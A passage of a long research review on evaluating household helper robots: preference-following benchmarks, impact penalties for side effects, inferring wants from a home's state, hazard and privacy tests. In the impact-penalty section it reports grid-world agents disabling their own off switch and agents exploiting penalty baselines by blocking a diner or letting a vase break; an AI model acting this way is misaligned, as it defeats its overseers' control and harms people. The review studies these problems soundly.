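| 1 | The bat is in the kitchen | At every step |
| 2 | The ball is next to the bat | While 0 and 1 hold |
| 3 | The ball is in the closet | After 0 and 1 have held |
| 4 | The bat is in the closet | After 0 and 1 have held |

Suppose the ball and the bat are side by side in the closet when the task begins. Propositions 2, 3 and 4 already describe the scene correctly, but the program isn't checking them yet. The helper carries the ball to the kitchen, which satisfies proposition 0, and then the bat, which satisfies proposition 1. Only then does the program start to check whether they are next to each other (no more than half a meter apart). The helper puts them together and takes both back to the closet, which satisfies propositions 3 and 4. The natural constraints to add are that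 the kitchen comes before the closet and that both objects are still in the closet at the end.

The program reports the share of propositions satisfied, and the task succeeds only if that share is 100%. A helper that visits the kitchen but never puts the ball next to the bat satisfies at most four of the five propositions and fails. A test of only the final state would pass that helper, as well as one that never moved, because the ball and the bat finish where they started.

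Chang and colleagues had a language model, CodeLlama-70B, write these programs, and at first only half were correct. Accuracy rose to 92% when they gave the model a similar program that people had already corrected. Mistakes about order were the most common kind in tasks with spatial requirements, affecting 7% of a sample of 100. People checked every task in the validation and test sets, so these errors mostly affect the training data.

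The helpers also had trouble with order. With Llama-3.1-70B as the planner, the success rate was 27% lower on tasks with a required order than on tasks without constraints. That model is from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

PARTNR can express many preferences about which objects are used and in what order, but hardly any about how they are used. Its 12 predicates cover where things are and whether they are clean, full or switched on, but none describes grip, speed or noise. The constraints also have no counterpart to `always`, so the evaluation function can't forbid a helper from putting a crystal glass on the floor while it makes room on the table, even though the simulator can detect this. Scores are the same whether the person or the robot does the work. Chang and colleagues intended this, so that the same function could evaluate any number of agents.

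### Personal objects and routines

Even when a benchmark can refer to a particular cup, the helper has to know which cup the person means. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) uses tasks from PARTNR to test whether helpers remember this, with 438 episodes in 12 simulated homes. In the first stage, the instruction fully describes the objects and places and adds a personal fact, for example that a certain cup is the user's favorite. In the second, the helper gets the same task, but the instruction identifies the cup only as "my favorite cup". A similar object with a different appearance is nearby, so the helper can't rely on there being only one cup. The helper is given five memories of earlier tasks, always including the one it needs.

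| Model | Success with the full instruction | With one memory needed | With two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

The models' performance dropped only slightly when they just had to identify a personal object. They did much worse with routines that involve several objects and places, such as "my remote work setup". One helper put toys on the table in the TV room, which was a sensible guess, but its memory included a record that this user kept them on a bench. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a helper could remember now.

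The paper describes a routine as a sequence of objects and places, but its test defines the goal only by where objects must be at the end. A helper that sets up the desk in the wrong order therefore still succeeds if everything ends up in the right place. The paper also proposes a memory that stores the order of steps within a routine, so a helper could remember an order that the goal doesn't require.

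It is also hard to tell from watching someone load a dishwasher whether they care about the order, because everyone loads it in some order. Suppose a person doesn't care, and is equally likely to start with the plates or the glasses. The chance that they start with the plates five times in a row is (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%, so five loads that all start with the plates are much better evidence of a habit than one. But the habit may exist only because the plates are nearest the machine, in which case the person might be happy for the helper to load the plates last.

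People can also judge from the result whether a helper met someone's preference. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for 15 household activities in 22 scenes. Each type of task has a stated preference, such as laying everything flat on the table instead of stacking it. Participants look at an image of the finished scene and rate from 0 to 10 how well it meets that preference. The overall score averages these ratings with one that a program calculates.

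In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to infer a preference from how someone rearranged objects on a table, then apply it to a new table. On applying preferences about plain boxes and cylinders, it scored 85.5 when its prompt included examples of such reasoning and 66.7 when it didn't. The scores were closer for everyday objects, at 93.3 with examples and 89.0 without.

Ratings like these can reflect how a table looks as a whole, which is hard to express in predicates. But Li, Jiao and colleagues gave participants the preference to judge against, and do not report how many took part. They also say they consider only preferences about the outcomes of planning. Someone looking at a picture of a tidy table can't tell whether the robot lifted the plates into place or dragged them across the wood.

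### Scoring manner separately

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how a robot does a task separately from whether it finishes. It builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a mug on a table. The robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce the arm's movements. The instruction names a task and, in most cases, a preference. There are 37 preferences of three types:

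- 8 concern motion, such as slowing down or keeping away from the stove.
- 14 concern skill, such as picking up an object by its handle.
- 15 come from a user profile, such as preferring red objects or dairy products.

A program checks speed and distance from the recorded trajectory. For a grip, it uses key points in the movement and a vision model that inspects the images. Each run then gets a label *d* of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well it satisfied the preference. The preference score is the average label, and runs that fail the task count as zero:

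preference score = (1/*N*) Σ (1 if run *n* completed the task, otherwise 0) × *d<sub>n</sub>*

The best of the six models without special training was π<sub>0.5</sub>, which completed 97.6% of tasks that came with no preference. Its results with preferences were as follows, before and after training on examples of the preferences:

| Type of preference | Task success before | Preference score before | Task success after | Preference score after |
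|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5 | 24.4 | 90.0 | 85.4 |
| Skill | 100.0 | 25.0 | 78.9 | 76.7 |
| User profile | 19.1 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 85.2 |

Before training, the robot almost always completed the task it was given but largely ignored the preference about how to do it. A success rate alone would not have shown this. Dividing the score of 24.4 by the success rate gives an average label of 0.25 for the completed runs. The robot would get the same average if every completed run earned the lowest label above zero, so the score doesn't mean that it kept to the preference in a quarter of its runs.

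The user-profile results look different because these preferences change which object the robot should pick up, or where it should go. A robot that chooses the wrong object fails the task, so task success and the preference score were equal for all six untrained models. An ordinary success test can therefore detect when the robot chooses the wrong object, as long as the researcher has written the right one into the goal, but it can't detect a bad grip.

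The preferences seem realistic. Fifteen people rated their real-world plausibility at 8.35 out of 10 on average. But Li, Tang and colleagues chose only preferences that people can put into words and a program can measure. None of the 37 is about noise or the order of steps. The robot also works alone, with nobody around who could be annoyed by it. One of the motion preferences, "slow down", would count against a helper in Watch-And-Help, where every extra step lowers the reward.

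### Can manner wait for later training?

A researcher might reply that how each family likes its plates carried is a detail engineers can teach a helper later, and that a benchmark should first test whether the helper can find the plates and get them to the table. The LIBERO-PeRM results give this view some support. Training raised the score for motion preferences from 24.4 to 85.4, and most runs that succeeded after training also followed the preference.

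The robot's training carried over only partly to rooms with a different layout. Across all the preferences, task success fell from 85.0% to 37.5%, and the preference score fell from 82.5 to 28.4. Much of this drop came from failing the task. The average label among successful runs fell from about 0.97 to 0.76, still far above the 0.25 for motion and skill before training. The robot had learned something general about the preferences but often couldn't complete the task in the new room. This matters for a household helper because homes have different layouts.

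The timing of the training also mattered. Li, Tang and colleagues trained one version of the robot on ordinary tasks first and on preferences afterwards, as the objection recommends. It completed only 52.3% of the tasks that came with no preference, while a version trained on both kinds of task together completed 91.0%. The version with mixed training also had the higher overall preference score, at 84.5 against 74.7. However, it scored only 66.1 on motion preferences, compared with 85.4 for a robot trained on preferences alone.

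The robot also did poorly when it had to combine preferences it had learned separately, completing a task that required two of them in only 25% of runs. Someone who wants their mug held by the handle and kept away from the laptop is asking for such a combination.

The objection is strongest for grips and speeds, which engineers can often change without altering the rest of the plan. It is weaker for the choice of objects and the order of steps, because a gentler arm movement won't help if the plan already calls for fetching the crystal or laying the plates before wiping the table. Engineers who leave manner until later also need a way to tell whether the later training has worked, and checking where the mug ended up isn't enough.

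## Does the helper answer for changes that were not part of the goal?

A helper can bring the right mug, hold it by the handle and wipe the table first, but still leave a cupboard open and break a vase. These are side effects, changes the helper makes to the home that the stated goal neither requires nor rules out.

The predicates in a placement goal cover so little of the home that almost any change to it can be a side effect. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a warning from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others that an objective about one part of the environment may imply indifference to the rest. An agent might then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. The omitted-attributes theorem is one mathematical version of this warning.

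### Listing everything that must stay the same

A researcher could add predicates for the drawers and the vase. A program could generate the whole list from the scene graph by requiring everything outside the goal to end up where it started, so the list's length isn't the main obstacle. Some robot tests already use a similar blanket rule. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) includes a task in which someone shuffles the objects in a scene while the robot can't see. The robot succeeds if every object ends up back in its initial pose.

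That rule works because putting things back is the whole task. Most chores require other changes too. To lay a table, a helper may have to move the newspaper and use the last napkins. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that has to cross a room with a vase in its path with one that has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but only the omelette requires the breakage. The list would therefore need different exceptions for each chore, and someone would have to think of them in advance.

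Krakovna and colleagues accept that explicit lists can be good enough for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments, but they doubt that lists will scale to more complex and varied ones, because they take so much human input. People also leave things off. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that preferences about what not to do are easy to forget because the home already satisfies them, so people may not think to mention the vase while it is safe on its shelf.

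Since the 1960s, computer scientists have called a version of this difficulty the frame problem. A description of an action has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes.

### Tidiness written in by hand

Designers of household benchmarks noticed that some of these wants were missing and added a few. In Watch-And-Help, for example, a rule makes Alice close containers. One of the helpers that Puig and colleagues tested uses the same planner as Alice, so it presumably closes containers too.

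The learned helpers have no such rule, and their training doesn't teach them one. The low-level policy earns a reward of 10 for grabbing the correct object or putting it in the correct place, and 0.05 for being close to the object or the place, but nothing for closing a door.

The NOPA helper goes further, with a penalty for changing the home. At each step it considers many possible subgoals, each of which is one edge of the scene graph, such as a plate being on the table. Puig and colleagues give each subgoal *e* a value, and the helper works on the one with the highest:

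*V*(*e*) = *w*<sub>r</sub> *p*(*e*) max(*L*<sub>M</sub>(*e*) − *L*<sub>H</sub>(*e*), 0) − *w*<sub>c</sub> *L*<sub>H</sub>(*e*) − *w*<sub>m</sub> [*D*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *ŝ*(*e*)) − *D*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>t</sub>)]

- The first term is the expected time saved. *L*<sub>M</sub>(*e*) is the number of steps the person (the "main agent") would need to reach the subgoal, and *L*<sub>H</sub>(*e*) is the number the helper would need. The helper multiplies the saving by *p*(*e*), the share of its current predictions about the person in which the subgoal appears.
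- The second term is the helper's own effort, again in steps.
- The third term is the extra change to the home. *D* measures the difference between two states, *s*<sub>0</sub> is the initial state, *s*<sub>t</sub> is the current one, and *ŝ*(*e*) is the state after the helper reaches the subgoal.

The weights are 1 for time saved, 1 for effort and 5 for change. Suppose the measure of change, *D*, goes up by 1 for each object out of its original place. The helper could put a plate on the table in 10 steps, while the person would need 30. If all of the helper's predictions include the plate, moving it saves 20 steps and has a value of 20 − 10 − 5 = 5. If only half of them include it, the expected saving drops to 10 steps and the value to 10 − 10 − 5 = −5. Standing still has a value of 0, so in the second case the helper leaves the plate where it is.

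The third term also gives the helper a reason to put things back. In one of the paper's examples, the helper has picked up a fork when it infers that the table needs no more forks. Returning the fork saves the person no time, so the first term is zero. If the drawer is 3 steps away, the value is 0 − 3 + 5 = 2, and the helper returns the fork. Without the third term, the value would be −3, and the helper would have no reason to return it.

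Puig and colleagues tested a version of the helper with the weight on change set to zero, which removed the penalty for changing the home. It made 11.2% more unnecessary changes, but its speedup was only marginally lower. Speedup alone therefore barely distinguishes the two helpers, even though one is noticeably messier. The result also shows that a helper can be tidier without being slower, since the one with the penalty was, if anything, slightly faster.

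Researchers still write such wants by hand, sometimes in plain English. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a language model plays a person whose robot sometimes moves things without being asked. In one example, the robot has put the person's laptop on the sofa. The prompt instructs the simulated person to minimize their own effort and to undo the robot's move only if leaving the object there would do active harm, such as food spoiling, or if they have no foreseeable use for it. That description would fit many people, but not someone who simply dislikes having their laptop moved. The simulation includes such a person only if a researcher writes one.

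### A general penalty for impact

An impact penalty tries to cover unwanted changes without naming them. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

*r*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) − *β* *d*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>; *s*′<sub>t+1</sub>)

Here *d* measures how far the new state is from a baseline state *s*′, and *β* sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable *β*, the agent walks around the vase, because the detour barely reduces its reward, but still breaks the eggs, because it can't earn the reward for the omelette any other way.

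The designer has to choose a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues show that the obvious choices create bad incentives:

| Baseline | The penalty compares the home with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How it was when the agent began | In a sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry diner can't eat it. |
| Inaction | How it would be if the agent had never done anything | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts it back on the belt to break. |
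| Stepwise inaction | How it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent puts a vase on the belt, and the penalty misses the later crash unless the designer also simulates what happens next. |

In the sushi restaurant example, the diner's meal is an irreversible change, so the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping the diner from eating. In the vase example, the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can stop the penalties by letting the vase break.

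The NOPA helper compares the home with its starting state, so it could have a similar problem. If the person takes a book from the shelf to the sofa, the formula as printed gives the helper credit for putting it back, because that makes the home more like it was at the start. The helper gets this credit regardless of who moved the book. Puig and colleagues don't report any such behavior, but their simulated person has no reason to move things that are not part of the goal, whereas real people often do.

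The designer also needs a measure of distance. A simple one is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But once the agent has broken one vase, getting back is impossible and the penalty is already at its maximum, so breaking another hundred adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>x</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

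*R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if getting there takes time. The sum runs over all states, so *d* is the average loss of access to them.

For example, suppose the only things that vary in a room are the agent's position and whether each of several vases is whole or broken. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the half of all states in which that vase is whole, so *d* is 0.5 (ignoring travel time). Breaking a second vase raises *d* to 0.75, and breaking a third raises it to 0.875.

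For the invented dinner, the version that ignores travel time penalizes only irreversible changes, so it would penalize a helper for smashing the inherited crystal but not for leaving five drawers open. The version that includes travel time adds a small penalty for the drawers. Both treat the crystal and a supermarket glass as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from people, which would mean finding out what each household values.

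Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with the task. For each one, *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect after taking action *a*, and *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅) is the most it could expect after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is the total difference:

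penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

The agent divides this by a scale, which can be the sum of the *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅), and multiplies the result by a weight *λ*. Suppose three auxiliary rewards are worth 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing. Breaking the vase cuts the second from 8 to 2, because that reward depends on the vase. The penalty before scaling is 6, and the scale is 24. With *λ* = 0.67, the value in the main experiments, the agent loses about 0.17 from its reward.

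The auxiliary rewards in the experiments were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues explain that an agent's ability to reach one goal tends to correlate with its ability to reach others. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, including any the designer forgot. In five small grid worlds, the planning version of their agent passed every test. An ordinary learning agent failed three by pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, and disabling its own off switch.

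The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this so that the agent would gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. If the agent is about to be shut off, disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to useful changes. A helper that clears a blocked hallway can reach more of the home, and the penalty grows with the improvement. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing every difference can make it harder for an agent to create desirable change.

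Both methods are also far from working in a kitchen. Exact relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say isn't tractable beyond grid worlds. A home with 50 objects that could each be in 10 places has 10<sup>50</sup> arrangements. Attainable utility preservation avoids comparing all pairs of states, but the agent still has to learn what it could achieve under each auxiliary reward.

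It isn't always clear what "doing nothing" should mean, either. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash. The baseline then includes the crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed this work in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They found the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but concluded that important challenges remained. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent is running, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This makes the weight easier to set, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

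### Learning what people want from how they keep their home

Shah and colleagues start from the observation that a home isn't in a random state when a robot arrives. People have been living in it and arranging it to suit themselves, so the robot can treat its condition as evidence of what they want. Their main example works like this:

1. Alice tells a household robot to go to the purple door. She forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room.
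2. Before moving, the robot observes the room. Alice has been walking around in it for some time, and the vase is whole.
3. The robot considers different reward functions that Alice might have, and works out how she would probably have moved under each.
4. If she didn't care about vases, she would often have walked straight through this one. If she did care, she would have gone around it. The whole vase is therefore much more likely under a reward that penalizes breaking it.
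5. The carpet would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on it, so the robot learns little about carpets.
6. The robot combines the reward it has inferred with the one Alice stated, and goes to the purple door without breaking the vase.

This evidence can be strong. Suppose there are two equally short routes across the room and one of them goes through the vase. Someone who didn't care would take each route half the time, so the vase would have a (1/2)<sup>10</sup> chance of surviving ten crossings, which is less than one in a thousand.

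In the general method, *θ* stands for the weights in Alice's reward, and the robot looks for the *θ* that makes the observed state *s*<sub>0</sub> most likely. It didn't see what Alice did, so it adds up the probabilities of every history that could have ended in that state:

*p*(*s*<sub>0</sub> | *θ*) = Σ<sub>histories ending in *s*<sub>0</sub></sub> *p*(history | *θ*)

It then acts on the sum *θ*<sub>Alice</sub> + *λθ*<sub>stated</sub>, where *λ* sets the weight of the explicit instruction. Shah and colleagues compared this method with two impact penalties and with an agent that followed the stated reward alone:

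| Test | Stated reward alone | Penalty for any changed feature | Relative reachability | Inference from the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to harvest, but no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, and the stated reward includes the train | Passes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Passes |
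| Train needs a battery, but the stated reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase that Alice had no reason to pass | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The agent that minimized changed features broke the toy train immediately, since a broken train stays in the same place. In the battery tests, the penalties apply to a change that people would welcome. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and a used battery is gone for good, so both penalties count using one as damage. The robot that infers what people want sees that one of the two original batteries is gone and that the train still works. It concludes that Alice wants the train running and delivers the other battery.

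In the last test, Alice's shortest route went nowhere near the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she had taken care to avoid it, and the robot walked through it. This happened only when the robot was given Alice's exact starting place. When it considered every possible starting place, some of her possible routes went past the vase, and the robot avoided it.

Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. The robot needs a model of how the environment works in advance, and a person has to choose the features it considers, such as the number of broken vases. The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been there. It learns little if it assumes too short a time, and if it assumes far too long a time, it treats two apples in a basket as evidence that she hardly cares about apples, because she could have picked many more.

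Alice's inferred reward usually favors leaving things as they are, but her request usually requires a change, so the two can conflict. Shah and colleagues warn that a robot able to infer tasks might also carry out a task it has inferred when Alice has explicitly asked for something else.

A helper could infer some of what a person wants from the state of an ordinary kitchen. Someone who cooks every day has to open the drawers, so a helper that finds them all closed has good reason to think the person closes them. If the everyday glasses are drying by the sink and the crystal in the nearest cabinet is dusty, the person probably avoids using the crystal. But not everything in a kitchen is how the person wants it. A pile of unwashed dishes may only mean the person was tired.

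In its current form, Watch-And-Help could not test this ability. For each task, Puig and colleagues randomize the initial state of the apartment where Bob helps. Alice hasn't lived there, so Bob can't learn anything about her from the closed drawers or where the glasses are.

### Hazards during the task

Some side effects are dangerous as well as annoying. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether helpers deal with risks that come up during housework, using 161 simulated scenarios with 388 safety risks in 10 categories. GPT-4o drafted safety principles from an existing set of household tasks, and people filtered them down to 30. Lu and colleagues then looked for risks already in the tasks and added new ones, for example by putting a bottle of oil on the stove. People ran a reference plan for each task in the simulator to check that a helper could complete it safely.

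Each safety condition has a trigger, a risky step in the task. For 24.2% of the risks, the program checks the condition just before that step. For example, a helper that has to put an apple on a plate may open the cabinet and find a dirty plate, which it has to clean before putting the apple on it. For the other 75.8%, the helper has to do something after the risky step, such as turning off the stove after cooking.

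The success rate counts every completed task. The safe success rate counts only those in which the helper also met every safety condition that came into play. Lu and colleagues ran the tests with a general reminder to consider hazards, with an instruction to identify the risks before planning, and with the exact safety conditions in the prompt. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate and the second is the safe success rate, both as percentages:

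| Model | General reminder | Identify risks first | Exact conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |

With only a general reminder, GPT-4o broke at least one safety condition in more than half of the tasks it completed. It met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after a risky step, but only 16.7% of those that applied before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a helper can often work out the later precautions from its own list of actions, but has to notice something in the scene to work out the earlier ones.

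Telling GPT-4o to identify the risks first didn't raise its safe success rate. It completed fewer tasks, mostly because it completed fewer of them unsafely. Giving it the exact conditions doubled its safe success rate. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is failing to notice risks, since the more capable models could usually deal with a risk once they knew about it.

These results are good evidence that a written list helps when someone can provide one. But *IS-Bench* scores only the conditions its designers listed, so a helper that breaks an ornament they didn't think of can still get a perfect safety score. The scenarios also contain no people, so every new risk comes from the helper's own actions.

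The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, but later work suggests that the problem persists. *EnvTrap* (2026) tests robot control models in pairs of scenes where an action that is safe in one layout is hazardous in the other. The models succeeded in 85.9% of the safe scenes on average, but in the altered scenes they triggered the hazard 83.6% of the time, with almost the same sequence of actions. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) found no documented training in safe physical planning for any of the models it evaluated, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. Researchers are also building separate hazard detectors. *EMBGuard* (2026) tests whether a detector raises the alarm at the right moment, using the *IS-Bench* tasks that require a precaution before a risky step.

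Other benchmarks have begun to score damage alongside success. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) keeps the tasks and success tests of existing benchmarks, including LIBERO, and adds a measure of how often a robot succeeds unsafely. The models that succeed most often are not always the safest. *RoboPRO* (2026) measures significant changes to objects that are not part of the task, and the force between the robot's arm and its surroundings. These measurements come close to measuring side effects directly, at least for collisions.

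A helper can also do harm by leaving things alone. *HomeLoop* (2026) tests helpers that can control devices in a simulated home and must decide whether to step in. Wrongful interventions were generally more common than missed ones, which supports a penalty on unnecessary change. But one model, Gemma, often failed to act when it should have. An impact penalty that uses inaction as the baseline would not correct this. A helper that ignores a pan burning on the stove would receive no penalty, because the home ends up as it would have if the helper had done nothing.

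### Homes do not reset

Simulated homes usually return to their original condition after each test. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this for the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which robots do simulated housework. Restarting the simulator took 7.6 minutes, so they kept it running and saved the scene once at the start. Restoring that scene before each episode took about 10 seconds. If they hadn't restored it, they explain, opened appliances, moved furniture and newly created particles could have carried over into the next episode.

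The reset makes the comparison fair because every episode starts under the same conditions. It also removes any mess the helper made, and the score doesn't include that mess because it counts only goal predicates. Larchenko and colleagues save the state of the scene's objects, including those unrelated to the task, at the start, every 30 steps and at the end, and this record could be used to find the mess.

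In a real home, each chore starts from the state the last one left. If a helper leaves two things out of place after each chore and nobody puts them back, up to a hundred things could be out of place after fifty chores. Both the person and the helper then have to search for things like the scissors. If researchers ran a series of chores without a reset, even speedup would reflect this untidiness, because later chores would take longer. Speedup would still not reflect damage that slows nobody down, such as a chip in the inherited crystal.

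## What does a helper need to know about a household, and who else learns it?

A helper that puts everything back in its place has still seen what was there. It may open a dozen drawers to find the forks, and it may watch someone for a long time to work out what they want. While doing so, it may find a diary or a bottle of pills unrelated to its task. The person may not want the helper to know about these things, and may mind even more if it shares that information with others.

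### Observation is free in the benchmarks

In Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues give Bob, the helper, a recording of every state and action as Alice does a chore, and Alice can't leave anything out. When Bob then helps her in a second apartment, he sees only what is in view. He has to search for the rest, and opening a bedside drawer takes him one step, the same as opening a cutlery drawer.

In Online Watch-And-Help, the helper doesn't even need to search. At every step it receives the person's latest action and the full state of the home, including the contents of closed drawers in rooms it has never entered. Puig and colleagues note that this assumption is common in research on helping people whose goals are unknown, and they plan to relax it. They define the helper's reward as

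*R*<sub>H</sub>(*s*, *a* | Γ) = E[1(*s* = *g*)] − *c*<sub>H</sub>(*a*)

The first term is the probability that the current state *s* satisfies the person's goal *g*, given Γ, everything the person has done so far. The second is the cost of the helper's action *a*. Neither term penalizes the helper for seeing something private. The formula the NOPA helper uses to choose its next subgoal penalizes effort and changes to the home, but not looking.

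Watching is also very useful to the helper. In one episode, a person is setting a kitchen table for three. At step 2 they walk towards the dishwasher, and the helper drops its guesses about apples and salmon because those are elsewhere. At step 8 they pick up a fork, and the helper, which has stood still until now, goes to get a plate. At step 10 they head for the kitchen table, which settles where the plates should go.

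In Watch-And-Help, the goal inference model missed many more of Alice's predicates when it saw only the last moment of the demonstration than when it saw all of it. In Online Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues also tried a helper that did not infer the goal and instead looked for steps useful under many randomly chosen goals, but it gave only a low speedup. Better help therefore tends to require more observation, and the scores give a helper no reason to observe less.

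### Privacy as appropriate flow

Someone who wants reminders to take their medicine wants the helper to know when they take it. Privacy therefore can't just mean secrecy, or the best helper would be the one that knew least. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account of privacy, called contextual integrity. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) summarizes it as the appropriate flow of information according to social norms and context.

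Nissenbaum describes a flow by its sender, its receiver, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes from one to the other. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Suppose a helper has learned that Alice takes a heart tablet at eight every evening. In each row below, the helper is the sender, Alice is the subject, and the information is her medicine routine:

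| Receiver | Terms | Does it fit the usual norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | She asked for reminders | Yes |
| A paramedic | Alice has collapsed | Yes, in most people's view |
| Her adult son | He asks, and nobody has consulted Alice | It depends on the family |
| A dinner guest | The guest wonders why Alice has left the table | No |
| A remote operator | The operator sees the bottle while steering the robot | It depends on what Alice agreed to |

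The helper might tell the guest about the tablet simply because the guest asked and the answer is true. If the goal is to have two plates and two glasses on the table, the helper gets the same score whether or not it mentions the tablet.

It is less clear whether the helper itself counts as a receiver. If it uses what it knows only to remind Alice, and nobody else can get the information, one could argue that her routine has spread no further than if she had written it in a note on the fridge. That argument fails if an employee of the manufacturer can look through the robot's cameras. Some people would reject it even if no employee could, because they don't want a machine in the house that records them at all.

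### Do language models leave private things alone?

Shen and colleagues tested 16 language models on more than 400 scenarios, written as structured text with descriptions of what a robot would see and hear. In one kind of scenario, the robot notices someone hiding a surprise gift on a desk and is then told to move everything on the desk elsewhere. The models' plans disturbed or revealed the private item in 71% to 98% of trials, depending on the model.

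The models did much better when they only had to choose among three actions, one of which violated the person's privacy, than when they had to write a plan. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting chose correctly every time, although 78% of its own plans had violated privacy. Some of this gap may come from weak planning more than a poor grasp of privacy, because several models also tried to pick up objects stuck under other things.

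In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the text with images, video and sound, in a simulator based on VirtualHome. They tested 12 models that can process images. In the hardest test, the model watches a video of someone hiding an item and hears them explain why, such as not wanting the children to see their pill bottles and ask about their health. Someone who doesn't know about the hidden item then gives an ordinary order, such as to take everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. From three possible actions, the model must choose the two that advance the task without touching the hidden item.

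| Model | Share of the harmless actions it selected | Share of its selections that left the secret alone | Selected exactly the right two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 93% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 85% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 67% | 15% |
| Random selection | 57% | 67% | 14% |

Gemini 3 Flash and several other models mostly selected all three actions. Replacing the sound with text made little difference, so the models were not simply mishearing the conversation. Stronger models have come out since, so the percentages may already be out of date.

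In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, models had to find a sensitive object, such as a medical record, among up to 20 objects. From the first set of views, they found it less often as the scene became more cluttered. After up to three rounds of closer views, most found it about 80% of the time, however cluttered the scene was. A helper that tries to look as little as possible may therefore still have to look closely at a document to find out that it shouldn't have. People found the object almost every time from the first set of views, so better vision would reduce the need for closer views.

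The helper also has to notice what people are doing. In a scenario about bringing water, nine out of ten models chose to talk to the resident even when the resident was on a phone call. Some of the stronger models made the opposite mistake in an empty office, where they knocked before cleaning or put it off. Across all these scenarios, the best model chose the action that people had rated most appropriate 65% of the time.

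These tests mainly cover handling objects and entering rooms. The dinner guest example involves telling someone a secret, a mistake recent models may avoid more easily. Shen and colleagues report that Gemini and GPT-5 models could complete an earlier text-based test of keeping secrets without leaking any.

### What people think of humanoids at home

Radka, Layne and Cakmak (2025), in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, ran two online studies with 40 and 36 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants saw AI-generated pictures of a humanoid robot helping an older person with eight tasks, and of a special-purpose robot for each task, such as a robot vacuum or a stairlift. In the second study, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with ten statements, including one about concern for their privacy during the task.

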